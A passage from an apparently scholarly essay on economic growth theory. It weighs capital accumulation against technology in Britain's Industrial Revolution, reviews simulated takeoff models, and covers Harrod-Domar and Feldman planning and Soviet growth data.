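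Capital accounts for 0.35 of the 1.1 percentage point rise in growth between the first two periods, or about a third, and labour accounts for rather more. Crafts argues that models in which firms invest in innovation can help explain why TFP growth rose so slowly. The new theories could also explain why Britain had more potential for growth than France. But Crafts treats the great inventions of the period as shocks from outside the economy, and concludes that the timing of the acceleration "remains elusive".

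These accounts can't refute the AK model on their own, because they assume that $\alpha$ is 0.4. Dividing the capital column by 0.4 gives capital growth of 0.6%, 1.5% and 2.25% a year, which is close to output growth in every period. The AK model predicts this, but so does Solow's model, in which capital growth follows output growth once the economy reaches its steady state.

The evidence against the AK model comes from how income was divided. In the model's pure form, all income goes to capital, but British workers received between half and 60% of national income. The model can fit this division if investment creates knowledge spillovers, as in Romer's 1986 model. The full return to capital would then have to be two and a half times what its owners earned. Growth accounting cannot rule this out, but nobody has found separate evidence of spillovers that large in this period.

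Another way to attribute more growth to capital is to count skills as capital. *Endogenous Growth or "Big Bang"* (Greasley and Oxley, 1997) gives physical capital a weight of 0.4 and human capital (skills and education) a weight of 0.6. With all income going to some kind of capital, TFP growth almost disappears. It is 0.1% a year for 1760 to 1780, zero for 1780 to 1831 and −0.2% for 1831 to 1873.

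This explanation requires a large improvement in skills. Their human capital figures, compared with the growth of the workforce, imply that human capital per worker nearly doubled between 1831 and 1873. Crafts objects that schooling increased only modestly, so each extra year would need an extraordinarily high return. This is a strong objection, because attributing the residual to skill explains growth only if there is evidence of those skills in school and apprenticeship records.

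### New technology inside new machines

Growth accounting can also understate technology's contribution. A spinning mill counts as capital, but nobody could build one until the spinning machine was invented. Crafts therefore separates investment in the industries that changed most: cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways. These industries account for 0.12 of the 0.22 percentage points that capital deepening contributed to growth. Adding this to TFP raises technology's share of growth in output per worker from 72% to 87%, leaving 13% for ordinary accumulation.

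The adjustment assumes that without the inventions, nobody would have invested the money elsewhere. If people would have, some of those 0.12 points should be attributed to saving. Capital's contribution to growth per worker is therefore best read as a range, from 13% to 28%.

Steam power was a small part of this technology until well into the nineteenth century. Britain had only about 160,000 steam horsepower in 1830, and water power was still cheaper for most users. Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830, counting both the engines and the productivity gains from them. From 1830 to 1860 it added 0.24 points a year, nearly all from railways. It is therefore hard to credit steam with an escape from the limits of land in the eighteenth century.

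### Do shocks leave a permanent mark?

Greasley and Oxley also tried to test growth models without measuring capital. Suppose a war destroys a tenth of a country's capital. With diminishing returns, the remaining capital earns more, so people rebuild and output returns to its old path. In an AK economy, the return on capital does not change, so output keeps growing at the same rate but stays a tenth below the old path permanently.

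The simplest version of the test uses the equation

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \text{trend} + \text{shock}_t$$

where $x_t$ is the logarithm of output in year $t$. If $\rho$ is below one, the effect of a shock fades. If it equals one, the effect is permanent, and statisticians say that the series has a unit root. The standard test asks whether the data can reject a unit root.

Greasley and Oxley (2010), in *Cliometrics and Time Series Econometrics*, bring together their results for British industrial output. They reject a unit root for 1700 to 1780 and for 1851 to 1913, but not for 1780 to 1851. They see the middle years as a distinct period in which shocks had lasting effects, and in their 1997 article they took such persistence as support for endogenous growth.

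They also measured how long shocks lasted, on a scale where zero means they fade completely and one means they last in full. The estimates are 0.13 for the first period, 0.61 for the Industrial Revolution and 0.45 afterwards. The middle estimate has a standard error of 0.26, so it can't be statistically distinguished from the later one. In a newer test in the same survey, shocks were permanent from 1700 to 1775 and from 1816 to 1853, but temporary from 1775 to 1816. Greasley and Oxley regard this as broad support for their view, yet it reverses the earlier result for the first decades of the Industrial Revolution.

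Crafts and Mills replied in 1994 that faster trend growth defines an industrial revolution, whatever happens to shocks. They also argued that the test had compared a unit root with the wrong alternative. If the trend bends upwards, a test that allows only a straight line will misclassify the bend as a series of permanent shocks. When they allowed for a curved trend, they rejected the unit root. In *Endogenous Innovation, Trend Growth, and the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), they found the later challenge "interesting but ultimately unconvincing".

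They repeat the exercise on the newer data in their 2016 paper. With a straight trend, industrial output from 1782 to 1851 still appears to have a unit root. With a curved trend from 1782 to 1913, the test firmly rejects one. Output per head also returns to its trend in every period, provided the trend can break in 1707 and 1822. Without those two breaks, the test does not reject a unit root in the data after 1663.

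The result depends on which changes count as shocks and which as part of the trend. Crafts and Mills treat the biggest change, in 1822, as a break in the trend. Their test can therefore show that ordinary good and bad years had no permanent effect, but not why the trend broke.

Neither result settles the question about capital. Permanent shocks would fit an AK model, but they would fit Solow's model equally well if the shocks were inventions, because people do not forget an invention. Temporary shocks are more informative, since an AK economy should not return to its old path, but the test is weak over a few decades. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, British growth rates and 2.5% of capital wearing out each year, an economy in Solow's model takes about 25 years to recover half the ground lost when capital is destroyed. In yearly data this means a $\rho$ of about 0.97, which is hard to distinguish from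 1 using 71 observations.

### Profits, saving and stagnant wages

Growth accounting takes the growth of capital as given. Explaining that growth requires a model of the whole economy in which saving responds to incomes and prices. Stokey (2001) uses such a model for the whole period in *A quantitative model of the British industrial revolution, 1780-1850*. Allen uses a simpler model to explain how technology, profits and investment affected one another.

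Allen starts by asking why output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen names the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Most of the income growth that workers did not receive went to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%.

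Lewis's theory predicts these two phases, since wages should stagnate until industry has absorbed the surplus workers. Allen nonetheless rejects it as an explanation for Britain. Only 36% of the workforce was in farming in 1801, compared with 75% to 80% in the countries Lewis had in mind. Poor relief encouraged people to stay in the countryside, and British wages were among the highest in Europe and Asia, well above subsistence.

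His alternative adds land to Solow's model and assumes that saving comes out of profits and rents instead of total income. In this model, new technology makes each worker more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. Capital becomes scarce relative to this larger effective workforce, and because machines and workers are poor substitutes, both the return on capital and its share of income rise. Owners save part of the extra profits, so the capital stock grows faster. Around the middle of the century capital catches up, and wages begin to rise with productivity.

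By a rough calculation, if owners of capital invest 30% of their profits and nobody else saves, a rise in the profit share from 20% to 40% raises investment from 6% of output to 12%. This is about the increase in Crafts's figures, and it occurs without anyone becoming thriftier. Lewis and Rostow were right that investment rose along with industry, but in Allen's simulations technical progress is the prime mover. Capital accumulation is a necessary complement, because profits pay for the machines that the new technology requires.

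The episode also counts against a simple AK model. In that model, the return on capital is constant when technology is fixed, but in Britain it rose from about 10% to over 20%. The rise in profits is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below one.

Allen chose his model's parameters to reproduce known trends in output and incomes, so its close fit is not a prediction. The model takes technical progress as an input, so it does not explain why technology improved faster after 1800. Other historians blame the stagnant wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain. Clark disputes that wages stagnated, because he estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing, but if Clark is right, there was no surge in profits to pay for the investment.

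### Capital and the escape from land

Capital might also have helped in a way that income per worker does not show, by making land less important. Tepper and Borowiecki measure this with the fastest rate at which population could grow without making people poorer:

$$\text{sustainable growth} = \frac{\text{TFP growth} + \beta_K \times \text{growth of capital per worker}}{\gamma} + \text{growth of usable land}$$

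Here $\gamma$ is land's share of income and $\beta_K$ is capital's. A small $\gamma$ raises the result because adding people to the same land then reduces output per person only slightly. From 1830 to 1860, TFP grew 0.88% a year, capital per worker 1.30% and usable land 0.53%. Capital's share was 0.39 and land's was 0.11, so the formula gives about 13% a year.

Tepper and Borowiecki estimate that Britain's population could have grown by 1.9% a year from 1700 to 1760, and by 2.8% a year from 1780 to 1800, without lowering living standards. It never grew faster than about 1.5% a year, so from the 1780s the economy could improve faster than the population grew, although wages and output per head still showed little sign of it. They use this to reconcile the slow growth in the revised figures with the older idea of a revolution.

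The 13% is high mainly because the formula divides by a small number, and it would go to infinity if land's share fell to zero. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of how fast Britain could have grown.

In their breakdown of the 13 points, the shift away from land contributes 7.3, TFP 3.2 and capital deepening only 1.5. Coal contributes 0.5, so it also looks minor, at least as a direct replacement for woodland. Before 1830, capital deepening never contributes more than about a third of a point.

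Capital's small share depends partly on the method. Tepper and Borowiecki calculate what capital would have contributed if land had still mattered as much as in 1600, and they credit the rest to structural change. With land's actual share from 1830 to 1860, capital deepening contributes 4.6 points, or about a third of the total. Some of the structural change also needed capital, since people could not leave farming for industry until someone had built mills and housing. The breakdown is an accounting exercise, as Tepper and Borowiecki acknowledge, and does not identify causes.

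The size of the shift is also uncertain. Their preferred figures put land's share of income at 23% in 1700, but an alternative based on Broadberry's workforce estimates puts it at 14%. If the lower figure is right, land's share had less room to fall, and structural change explains less of the increase.

### How much of the takeoff can capital carry?

The most relevant figure is capital's share of the acceleration in growth. The table uses Allen's growth accounts to compare two later periods with 1760 to 1800. The third column weights capital by its 35% share of income, as Allen does. The last column uses a weight of one, the highest an AK model allows.

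| Period | Rise in growth of output per worker | From capital, at its income share | From capital, at a weight of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–30 | 0.37 points | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1830–60 | 0.86 points | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Capital per worker grew hardly any faster from 1800 to 1830 than before. Weighted by capital's share of income, it explains about a twentieth of the first acceleration in growth, and even under AK assumptions it explains only about a sixth. Faster TFP growth explains the rest, and also made up for the growing shortage of land per worker. For 1830 to 1860, capital explains 30% of the acceleration when weighted by its income share and would explain most of it under AK assumptions, but by then productivity had been growing faster for a generation. This order of events fits Allen's account better than Rostow's.

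Better data could change these shares, since evidence on capital before 1800 is especially sparse. But even large errors would not overturn the first result. For capital, weighted by its share of income, to explain even half of the first acceleration, growth in capital per worker would have had to rise by about 0.5 percentage points, roughly nine times the estimated increase.

Capital accumulation was still essential, although figures per worker don't show this. Most new capital went to equip a workforce that was growing 1.2% a year. If the capital stock had stayed at its 1780 level while the workforce and TFP grew as they did, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.07% a year, or 6% by 1860, instead of 86%. Britain's Industrial Revolution eventually required heavy investment, but more investment at the old level of technology would not have started it.

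## Do models fitted to economic history get the date of the takeoff right?

If extra investment did not start Britain's takeoff, a growth model must include another cause. Economists have simulated economies with factories that become profitable once their technology is good enough, markets that grow large enough to reward innovation, better pay for inventors, rising returns to schooling, or runs of good harvests. They then compare the results with the historical record. Several of these simulations follow the British record closely, but those that date the takeoff correctly do so because their builders chose a number to produce that date.

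### How to build a simulated takeoff

Desmet and Parente (2009), in *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry*, simulate England from 1300 to 2000. Their equations describe how people produce goods, spend their income and decide how many children to have. They take some parameter values from outside evidence, such as estimates of the time it takes to raise a child. They choose others to make the simulated economy match target facts, such as flat living standards before 1500 and long-run growth of 1.5% to 2% a year. They also choose a population and a level of farm productivity for 1300, then compute each 25-year period from the one before.

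Desmet and Parente fit their model mostly to data from before 1700 and after 1950, and they set its starting conditions so that the takeoff begins in 1750. The model can still be tested on the path from 1750 to 1950. Over that period, its simulated growth in output per person, population growth and farm employment all stay close to the historical record, and Desmet and Parente count all three as successes.

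Some of that success was likely in advance, because the targets required the simulated economy to begin growing in 1750 and end up at the modern growth rate. The rise and later fall of population growth is more impressive, because the targets only required population growth to be low at the start and the end.

### When factories start to pay

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, give people two ways to make the same good. One resembles a family farm and the other a factory:

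$$Y_{farm} = A_M K^{0.1}L^{0.6}T^{0.3}, \qquad Y_{factory} = A_S K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

Here $T$ is land, which is fixed, while capital and (at first) people are reproducible. The factory needs no land, so an economy that uses only factories can grow without running short of it. Both methods are available throughout history, but nobody builds a factory until its output is worth more than the inputs cost. With a wage $w$ and a rental price of capital $r$, this requires

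$$A_S > \left(\frac{r}{0.4}\right)^{0.4}\left(\frac{w}{0.6}\right)^{0.6}$$

The takeoff begins when factory productivity exceeds the right-hand side. As long as everyone farms, better farming leads to population growth that brings wages back to their old level, so this threshold stays constant. Factory technology that improves at any steady rate must eventually exceed it, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable. Preferences, technology and policy don't have to change at the moment of takeoff. The condition resembles the cost clause in the definition of full automation.

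Hansen and Prescott's simulation counts time in 35-year generations and gives no calendar date. Once factories appear, the share of capital and labour in farming takes three generations to fall below 1%. Hansen and Prescott set factory technology to improve fast enough to give the post-war growth rate of 2% a year per person, and they set population to respond to income as it has in various regions since 1750. The falling value of land is a better test because they did not target it. Simulated land values fall relative to output after the takeoff, and the value of American farmland fell from 88% of GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

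In the first version, factory technology improves at its post-war pace from the start. Britain's growth took much longer to reach that pace. Hansen and Prescott cite figures showing that output per hour grew about 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 2.2% from 1913 to 1989.

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, apply the model to Gregory Clark's estimates of English productivity, income and population from 1245 to 1845. Clark's data show how productive the old methods were, but not how productive factories would have been before anyone built them, so Hansen and colleagues construct that series themselves. They set factory productivity in 1745 to 25, the smallest whole number that makes the takeoff happen in that year. They then let it grow only 0.4% a year until 1870, because faster growth would have made population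 growth peak too early.

The simulated income per head follows Clark's series well, partly because Hansen and colleagues supply the model with Clark's productivity figures and a series of plagues. The simulated population fits less well. It grew more slowly than England's actual population after the plagues, especially after 1750.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the takeoff could not realistically have come much earlier. Productivity under the old methods peaked in the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which gave factory productivity time to catch up. The peak makes a fifteenth-century takeoff unlikely, because incomes were high then and factories would have had to pay high wages.

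But one of their experiments suggests that the stagnation had no effect on the date. When they let the old methods keep improving after 1445, factories still become profitable in 1745. The extra output supports a larger population, wages fall back, and the productivity that factories need to be profitable returns to its usual level. The date therefore depends almost entirely on factory productivity, the one series that nobody can observe before the takeoff. At the growth rate they assume, if factory productivity had been a tenth lower in 1745, factories would have become profitable about 25 years later, and if it had been half as high, nearly two centuries later.

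### Why small errors move the date by centuries

In Desmet and Parente's model, the takeoff begins when the market is large enough. People have different tastes, and a larger market supports a wider range of goods. Each good then has closer substitutes, which lowers the mark-up firms can charge over cost. Firms have to sell more to cover their fixed costs, so those that survive are larger and can spread the cost of a new production method over more sales.

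Their equations imply that firms start to innovate once the mark-up over marginal cost falls below an exact threshold, which is about 22% with the values they choose. Before then, farm productivity improves by only 0.04% a year. Because land is fixed, this supports population growth of 0.13% a year, and the market grows at the same rate.

Because the market grows so slowly, the takeoff date is very sensitive to its size. At 0.13% a year, a market that is 10% too small takes about 73 years to catch up. The third column below applies this calculation to three changes that Desmet and Parente simulated.

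| Change | Extra market growth needed | Delay by the rule | Simulated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm productivity starts 8% lower | 33% | 220 years | 225 years |
| Running a firm costs 10% more | 10% | 73 years | 100 years |
| Adopting new methods costs 10% more | 38% | 246 years | 250 years |

Slower progress matters too. If farm productivity grows by 0.028% a year instead of 0.038%, the takeoff comes about 75 years later. Doubling the country's land and population, which Desmet and Parente use to represent free trade with an identical country, has the largest effect. Firms then begin to innovate in 950 instead of 1525. (In the main simulation, growth speeds up noticeably only two centuries after the first innovations.)

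Nobody knows English production costs or farm productivity in 1300 to within 10%, so even if the theory were exactly right, it could not have dated the takeoff to within a century or two without using data from the takeoff. The same applies to any model in which an economy slowly approaches a threshold, because the error in the date equals the percentage error in the starting level divided by the growth rate.

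The simulation also understates changes that are central to the theory's mechanism. Desmet and Parente cite an estimate that British mark-ups fell by 67% after 1870, but their simulation gives a fall of 7%. American manufacturing plants became five times larger between 1870 and 1940, while the simulated ones only doubled in size. They describe these features as secondary, but a larger market is supposed to cause innovation through mark-ups and firm size, so these errors are more serious than an error in, say, the price of cloth would be.

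Their model contains no capital. People are the only reproducible input, and industry uses only labour. The model still tracks English growth about as well as models built around capital, so a good fit to the growth path is weak evidence about what caused the takeoff.

### Inventors and schools

Other models cover the whole world instead of England. Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, keeps Kremer's loop between population and ideas and adds the share of income that inventors receive, which represents property rights and other institutions that reward innovation. In his model, people and ideas are reproducible and land is fixed. Both the loop and a rise in inventors' share are central to the takeoff in his simulation.

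The share of income that goes to inventors has a large effect because raising it works like adding population. If inventors earn as much as other workers, this share equals the share of people who invent. A modest change in institutions could raise it from 0.2% to 1%, which would multiply research effort by five. On Kremer's figures, world population took from the year 1 to 1800 to grow by about that much.

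Jones's addition gives the model a plausible way to explain a sudden takeoff, since institutions can change much faster than populations. It also makes the date harder to test. The model does not explain why the share of income going to inventors rises, and there are no records of what that share was in 1500. The modeler has to choose its path, and that choice strongly affects the simulated date.

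Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 theory adds parents' choice between having more children and educating them better. At first, technology improves slowly, schooling is of little use, and parents spend extra income on larger families. The growing population gradually speeds up technical progress, until skills become valuable enough for parents to invest in them. Educated children then speed up progress further, and parents start having fewer children. Skills are a reproducible input that takes over from population size in driving progress.

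The original Galor-Weil theory uses general functions without numerical values. Lagerlöf (2006), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, gave it specific equations, took parameter values from data and related models, and simulated it. The model itself generated cycles in population and other variables, which died out as modern growth began. Such cycles could make a takeoff hard to identify while it is happening, because an improvement may be only the upswing of another cycle.

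The schooling mechanism fits the late nineteenth century better than the late eighteenth. As Crafts pointed out in objecting to other models built on skills, schooling in Britain rose only modestly during the Industrial Revolution, and birth rates did not begin their lasting fall until about 1880. Galor and Weil's theory accounts for this by dividing the escape from stagnation into two transitions, with population still growing fast during the first. That makes the theory more realistic, but it then has only the slow effect of population on technology to explain the start of Britain's takeoff.

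### What if the harvests had been worse?

In *Why England?* (2006), Voigtländer and Voth model only the first transition. Their simulation starts in 1700, when they estimate that 23% of English workers outside services were in manufacturing. Capital and people are reproducible, and land is fixed. When people have more to spend than they need for food, they buy manufactured goods and invest more. A larger capital stock contains more kinds of specialised machine, which makes all production more efficient.

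Growth in this model speeds up gradually, with no threshold date, as long as capital grows faster than population. That depends on how many children people have. English couples married later when times were bad, a response that Voigtländer and Voth estimate from historical birth and wage data. Later marriage lowers the birth rate, which keeps incomes above subsistence, so people can continue to save.

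The productivity benefit of capital is the most important parameter, and Voigtländer and Voth estimate it from data on the takeoff itself. They plot productivity growth against capital growth for four periods between 1700 and 1860 and find that each 1% of extra capital goes with 0.44% higher productivity. At that rate, capital's full return in manufacturing is 2.25 times what its owners earn, almost as large as the factor of 2.5 that a pure AK model would need to fit British incomes.

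The plot cannot show that capital caused the productivity growth, and Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that the causality could run the other way. Their simulation therefore shows what would follow if capital had large spillovers, but it is not independent evidence of them.

In Voigtländer and Voth's simulation without random shocks, income per head rises 2.3-fold by 1850, while the trends estimated by Crafts and Mills imply a rise of about 1.9-fold. Voigtländer and Voth also try other parameter values in three checks, and the rise stays between 2.0-fold and 2.6-fold. These checks are a weaker test than they appear, because in two of them Voigtländer and Voth also re-estimate the benefit from capital so that the model still matches the observed link between capital and productivity.

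Voigtländer and Voth then add good and bad harvests, with a size and persistence taken from English wages between 1600 and 1780, and run the simulation 1,000 times. In the median run, income rises by two thirds, and 49% of workers are in manufacturing by 1850, compared with 57% without the harvest shocks. Bad harvests hurt more than good ones help, because starvation reduces the population and the capital stock. England did better than the median run, and they suggest that a series of good harvests in the 1740s helped.

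The table compares the four simulations of England. The first two models' delays, shown in the last row, follow from the models' assumed growth rates for factory productivity.

| | Hansen and Prescott | Hansen and colleagues | Desmet and Parente | Voigtländer and Voth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible inputs | People, capital | People, capital | People | People, capital |
| What starts the takeoff | Factories become profitable | Factories become profitable | The market is large enough for innovation | Capital outgrows population |
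| Set from the takeoff or later | Modern growth rate, response of births to income | The same, plus factory productivity in 1745 | Starting date, modern growth rate | Productivity benefit of capital |
| Simulated date | None | 1745, chosen | 1750, chosen | Gradual from 1700 |
| Size | 2% a year per person eventually, chosen | 1.5% a year per person eventually, chosen | 1.5–2% a year per person eventually, chosen | Income per head up 2.3-fold by 1850 (record: about 1.9-fold) |
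| Effect of changing a parameter | Factories 10% less productive: 9 years later | Factories 10% less productive: 25 years later | Costs 10% higher: 100 to 250 years later | Income per head up 2.0 to 2.6-fold |

The first three models take both the date and the eventual growth rate as inputs. They can describe how an economy moves from one growth rate to another, but an economist in 1700 could not have used them to predict that the new rate would be 2% instead of 0.5% or 10%. Voigtländer and Voth come closer to predicting the size of the takeoff, but they use productivity data from the same period to do it.

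### Wood and coal

Land limits production in most of these models, and in England it supplied fuel as well as food. In a model by Jack Pezzey, David Stern and Yingying Lu, some industries burn wood and others burn coal. The supply of wood is fixed, but coal is available at a constant price, so people can get more of it by spending more output on mining. Although mining uses coal up, for a century or two it can play the same role as a reproducible input because its supply grows with the economy.

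Inventors in this model choose which industries to work on. As population grows, wood becomes scarce and expensive, more production moves to coal, and inventors earn more by improving machines that use coal. Their improvements make coal-using goods cheaper, which attracts more buyers and more inventors. The takeoff comes earlier when wood is scarcer, population grows faster, and the starting knowledge of coal technology is better. Under the opposite conditions, it may never happen.

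The result depends on how easily buyers can switch between goods made with wood and goods made with coal. Industry can stop depending on wood if they switch easily, but if they need both, the fixed supply of wood still limits the whole economy, just as scarce labour does when machines are poor substitutes for workers.

Unlike the others, this model can explain why growth differed between countries, since their geology and forests differed. The evidence on timing is less favourable. Steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, so coal-powered engines cannot account for the faster growth of total output from the 1780s. But coal also heated homes and furnaces, and growth accounting would miss any effect it had on what inventors chose to work on. The model therefore explains more convincingly why growth continued after 1830 than why it began.

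### Was it inevitable, and why Britain?

Economic historians have long distrusted models in which the outcome is fixed in advance. Voigtländer and Voth cite earlier periods of growth that ended. The Italian republics were once among the richest places in Europe and then declined, and the Netherlands stagnated at a high level of income. If rising productivity inevitably leads to a takeoff, it is hard to explain why these economies never took off, or why the takeoff came in Britain instead of France or China.

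Hansen and Prescott accept that their model leaves out institutions. They suggest that bad policy can keep factory productivity low and so delay the takeoff. This may be why England industrialised before China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been greater. The explanation is reasonable, but it can fit any country, because an economist who knows when a country industrialised can always find a level of factory productivity that gives the right date. Testing it would require measuring the obstacles to new technology separately and showing that they predict the order in which countries industrialised.

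A takeoff is not inevitable in Desmet and Parente's model, because industry never begins to innovate if population growth stops before the market reaches the critical size. They also reply to Crafts's objection that large countries did not grow faster than small ones. Their theory depends on the size of the market, and high transport costs and internal barriers can divide a populous country into many small markets. France had more people than England in 1700, but prices and transport costs suggest that England's market was better integrated. The reply is good but incomplete, because Desmet and Parente leave measuring the effective size of each country's market to future work.

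The long delays in Desmet and Parente's simulations also weaken arguments about institutions that rely on timing. Clark objects that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and property rights, was about a century too early to explain the Industrial Revolution. Desmet and Parente answer that better institutions could bring the takeoff forward even if it followed centuries later. If they are right, such long lags make timing weak evidence about causes, so Clark's objection fails, as does any argument that credits an institution because growth began soon after it.

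Another reply is to apply the theory only to the world as a whole. In Galor and Weil's theory, a larger world population speeds up technical progress, and some other factor can decide where the takeoff begins. As Voigtländer and Voth point out, this does not imply that the largest country should industrialise first. This reply avoids the objection about Britain but gives up most of the evidence for testing the theory, because the world has industrialised only once.

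Voigtländer and Voth answer the question most directly by estimating each country's chance of industrialising. With French values, their simulations have an average of 36.5% of workers in manufacturing by 1850, and income grows less than half as fast as in Britain. They estimate a less than 25% chance that France would have industrialised faster than Britain. China has almost no chance in their simulations. These results support Crafts's 1977 suggestion that Britain's lead over France may have owed much to luck.

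The simulated odds of a takeoff depend heavily on assumptions about births. With a Chinese birth rate, England's simulated income falls by 0.15% a year, and fewer than 5% of its workers are in manufacturing by 1850. With an English birth pattern but Chinese starting conditions, income grows by only 0.13% a year. Removing England's poor relief makes almost no difference.

Yet Voigtländer and Voth simplify the birth rates for France and China. They hold both constant, they say, to highlight the role of demography, although French births were already falling after 1800. Their Chinese rate of 4% a year, before subtracting deaths from hunger, comes from the peak just before China's birth rate began to fall. A lower or more flexible rate would improve China's chances, so it is too confident to put them at "almost none".

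Their starting conditions also contain part of the answer, because England already had a larger share of its workers in manufacturing in 1700 than France or China. Voigtländer and Voth attribute much of this lead to late marriage and low fertility, but their simulation takes the lead as given. It estimates how likely England was to industrialise first given its position in 1700, which is a narrower question than why the takeoff happened in Britain.

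## What happened when countries built up capital very fast?

Britain took about seventy years to double the share of output it invested. In the twentieth century, several countries did the same within a decade or two, often because their planners believed that only a shortage of capital held back growth. These economies all still needed people to run the machines, so their record shows what investment can do when labour is limited.

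### Growth targets from a single ratio

The Harrod-Domar model, named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, reduces growth to one division:

$$\text{growth} = \frac{\text{investment as a share of output}}{\text{ICOR}}$$

The incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) is the investment needed for each extra dollar of yearly output. A growth model with a constant ICOR is an AK model without depreciation, and it does not include labor as an input.

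*The Ghost of Financing Gap* (Easterly, 1999) shows how aid agencies used the formula. A 1996 study for the Swedish aid agency assumed a growth target of 9% to 10% for Vietnam and an ICOR of 3, and concluded that investment had to rise from 20% of output to about 30%. World Bank economists used the same ratio for Uganda with a growth target of 7%, which required investment of 21% of output. If a country saved less than the required amount, planners called the shortfall a financing gap and asked donors to fill it. More than 90% of the World Bank's country economists still used some version of this method in the 1990s.

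The method assumes that aid turns into investment and that investment raises growth soon afterwards. Easterly tested both assumptions. Investment rose at least one for one with aid in only 6 of 88 recipient countries, and in 36 it fell significantly as aid rose. Growth followed the previous year's investment as the formula requires in 4 of 138 countries. Only Tunisia passed both tests, which could easily be luck.

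High investment was not necessary for a few years of fast growth either. In a model with an incremental capital-output ratio of 3.5, growth of 7% requires investment of 24.5% of output. Only 11% of the four-year periods with growth that fast had that much investment beforehand.

Easterly also calculated how rich each country would have become if all its aid had gone into investment and the ICOR had been 3.5. Zambia started with a high investment rate and received a lot of aid, so the formula predicts that it would have become an industrialised country. His 2001 book *The Elusive Quest for Growth* puts Zambia's predicted income at about $20,000 a person and its actual income at about $600. The formula also predicted rapid growth in Chad and Guinea-Bissau but failed to predict it in Hong Kong, Singapore and Thailand. Across all the recipients, predicted and actual growth were slightly negatively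 correlated.

Zambia's large forecast error is weaker evidence about returns to capital than it appears, because the country's investment rate fell as aid rose and most of the capital assumed in the forecast never existed. Easterly tests only the short-run link between investment and growth, and he notes that other research generally finds a robust long-run relationship. His results are good evidence against using a fixed ratio to forecast growth, but testing the effects of capital accumulation requires a country that accumulated capital.

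### Machines that make machines

The Soviet Union did so on a model of its own. Feldman (1928), in *National Income and Its Growth*, a report for the state planning agency, divided the capital stock into two parts. One part, $K_u$, makes additional capital, and the other, $K_p$, keeps consumption at its current level. If each unit of capital produces $S$ units of net output a year, the economy adds $SK_u$ of capital a year. When both parts grow at the same rate,

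$$\text{growth} = S\,\frac{K_u}{K_u+K_p}$$

In Feldman's example, $S$ is 0.485. The economy grows 8.1% a year if $K_u$ is a fifth the size of $K_p$, and 16.2% if it is half the size. To raise the ratio from a fifth to a half, planners could put all of the machine-making sector's output back into that sector. The sector would then grow 48.5% a year and reach its new size in a little over two years, while consumption stayed flat. Before the end of the fifth year, consumption would be higher than it would have been without the change.

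This is the Harrod-Domar formula, except that the kind of factories a country has determines its investment share. A country full of textile mills cannot quickly raise investment, because looms do not make machine tools. The growth rate also cannot exceed $S$, which it approaches as nearly all capital goes into making more capital.

These numbers depend on Feldman's assumption that labour was "available in any quantity and composition". In the second part of the report, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth of the Quantities NDp, NDU*, he argued that capital was scarce and labour was not, because millions of Russians had no equipment beyond things like work gloves and shovels. He expected labour to become a limit eventually, but only in the distant future. *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth* (Hagemann, 2022) reports that the model attracted new interest after the war as countries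 such as India took up development planning.

### The Soviet record

Soviet investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to more than 20% in the mid-1930s, and eventually to more than a third. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reports the following annual growth rates.

| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
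| Capital | 9.0% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Labour | 3.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| TFP | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | −0.4% | −0.5% |

Between 1950 and 1985, capital grew about 15-fold, labour by 60% and output only 4.3-fold. If the incremental capital-output ratio had been constant, output would have grown in line with capital. Output grew more slowly than capital even before 1940, when the country still had many underemployed peasants.

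Feldman was more successful in explaining how to build capital quickly. In Allen's simulations of the 1930s, the non-farm capital stock grows 3.6% a year if planners reinvest 7% of producer goods in the industries that make them, as in the 1920s. It grows 8.8% a year, which matches the actual increase, if they reinvest 23%, as they did by the mid-1930s. Forcing peasants into collective farms, a policy that led to mass famine, added little to growth in these simulations. Allen also estimates that consumption per person rose by a quarter during the decade, although older research found no increase.

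Moving workers from farms into industry mattered as much as adding machinery. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, study the period using a neoclassical model with a farm sector and an industrial sector. Before the First World War, industrial workers produced far more than they earned. They attribute this gap to monopolies and barriers to new firms, which kept industry small. Soviet managers had to meet output targets instead of maximising profit, so they hired more workers, and the gap shrank.

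A 2014 draft by Cheremukhin and colleagues reports that Soviet output per person grew 4.4% a year from 1928 to 1939, while the share of workers in farming fell by 25 percentage points. It attributes 4.2 points of the annual growth to a shrinking gap between what labour and capital produced in industry and what they were paid. Capital's recovery from a low starting level added only 1.2 points, and falling productivity in industry subtracted 2.9. These estimates depend on the model, because the gap includes any unmeasured reason why industrial workers earned less than they produced. The fall in productivity still counts against "Big Push" theories, in which heavy investment across the economy makes industry more productive. By 1940, output per person was only just above its pre-1913 trend.

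### Why did Soviet growth fade?

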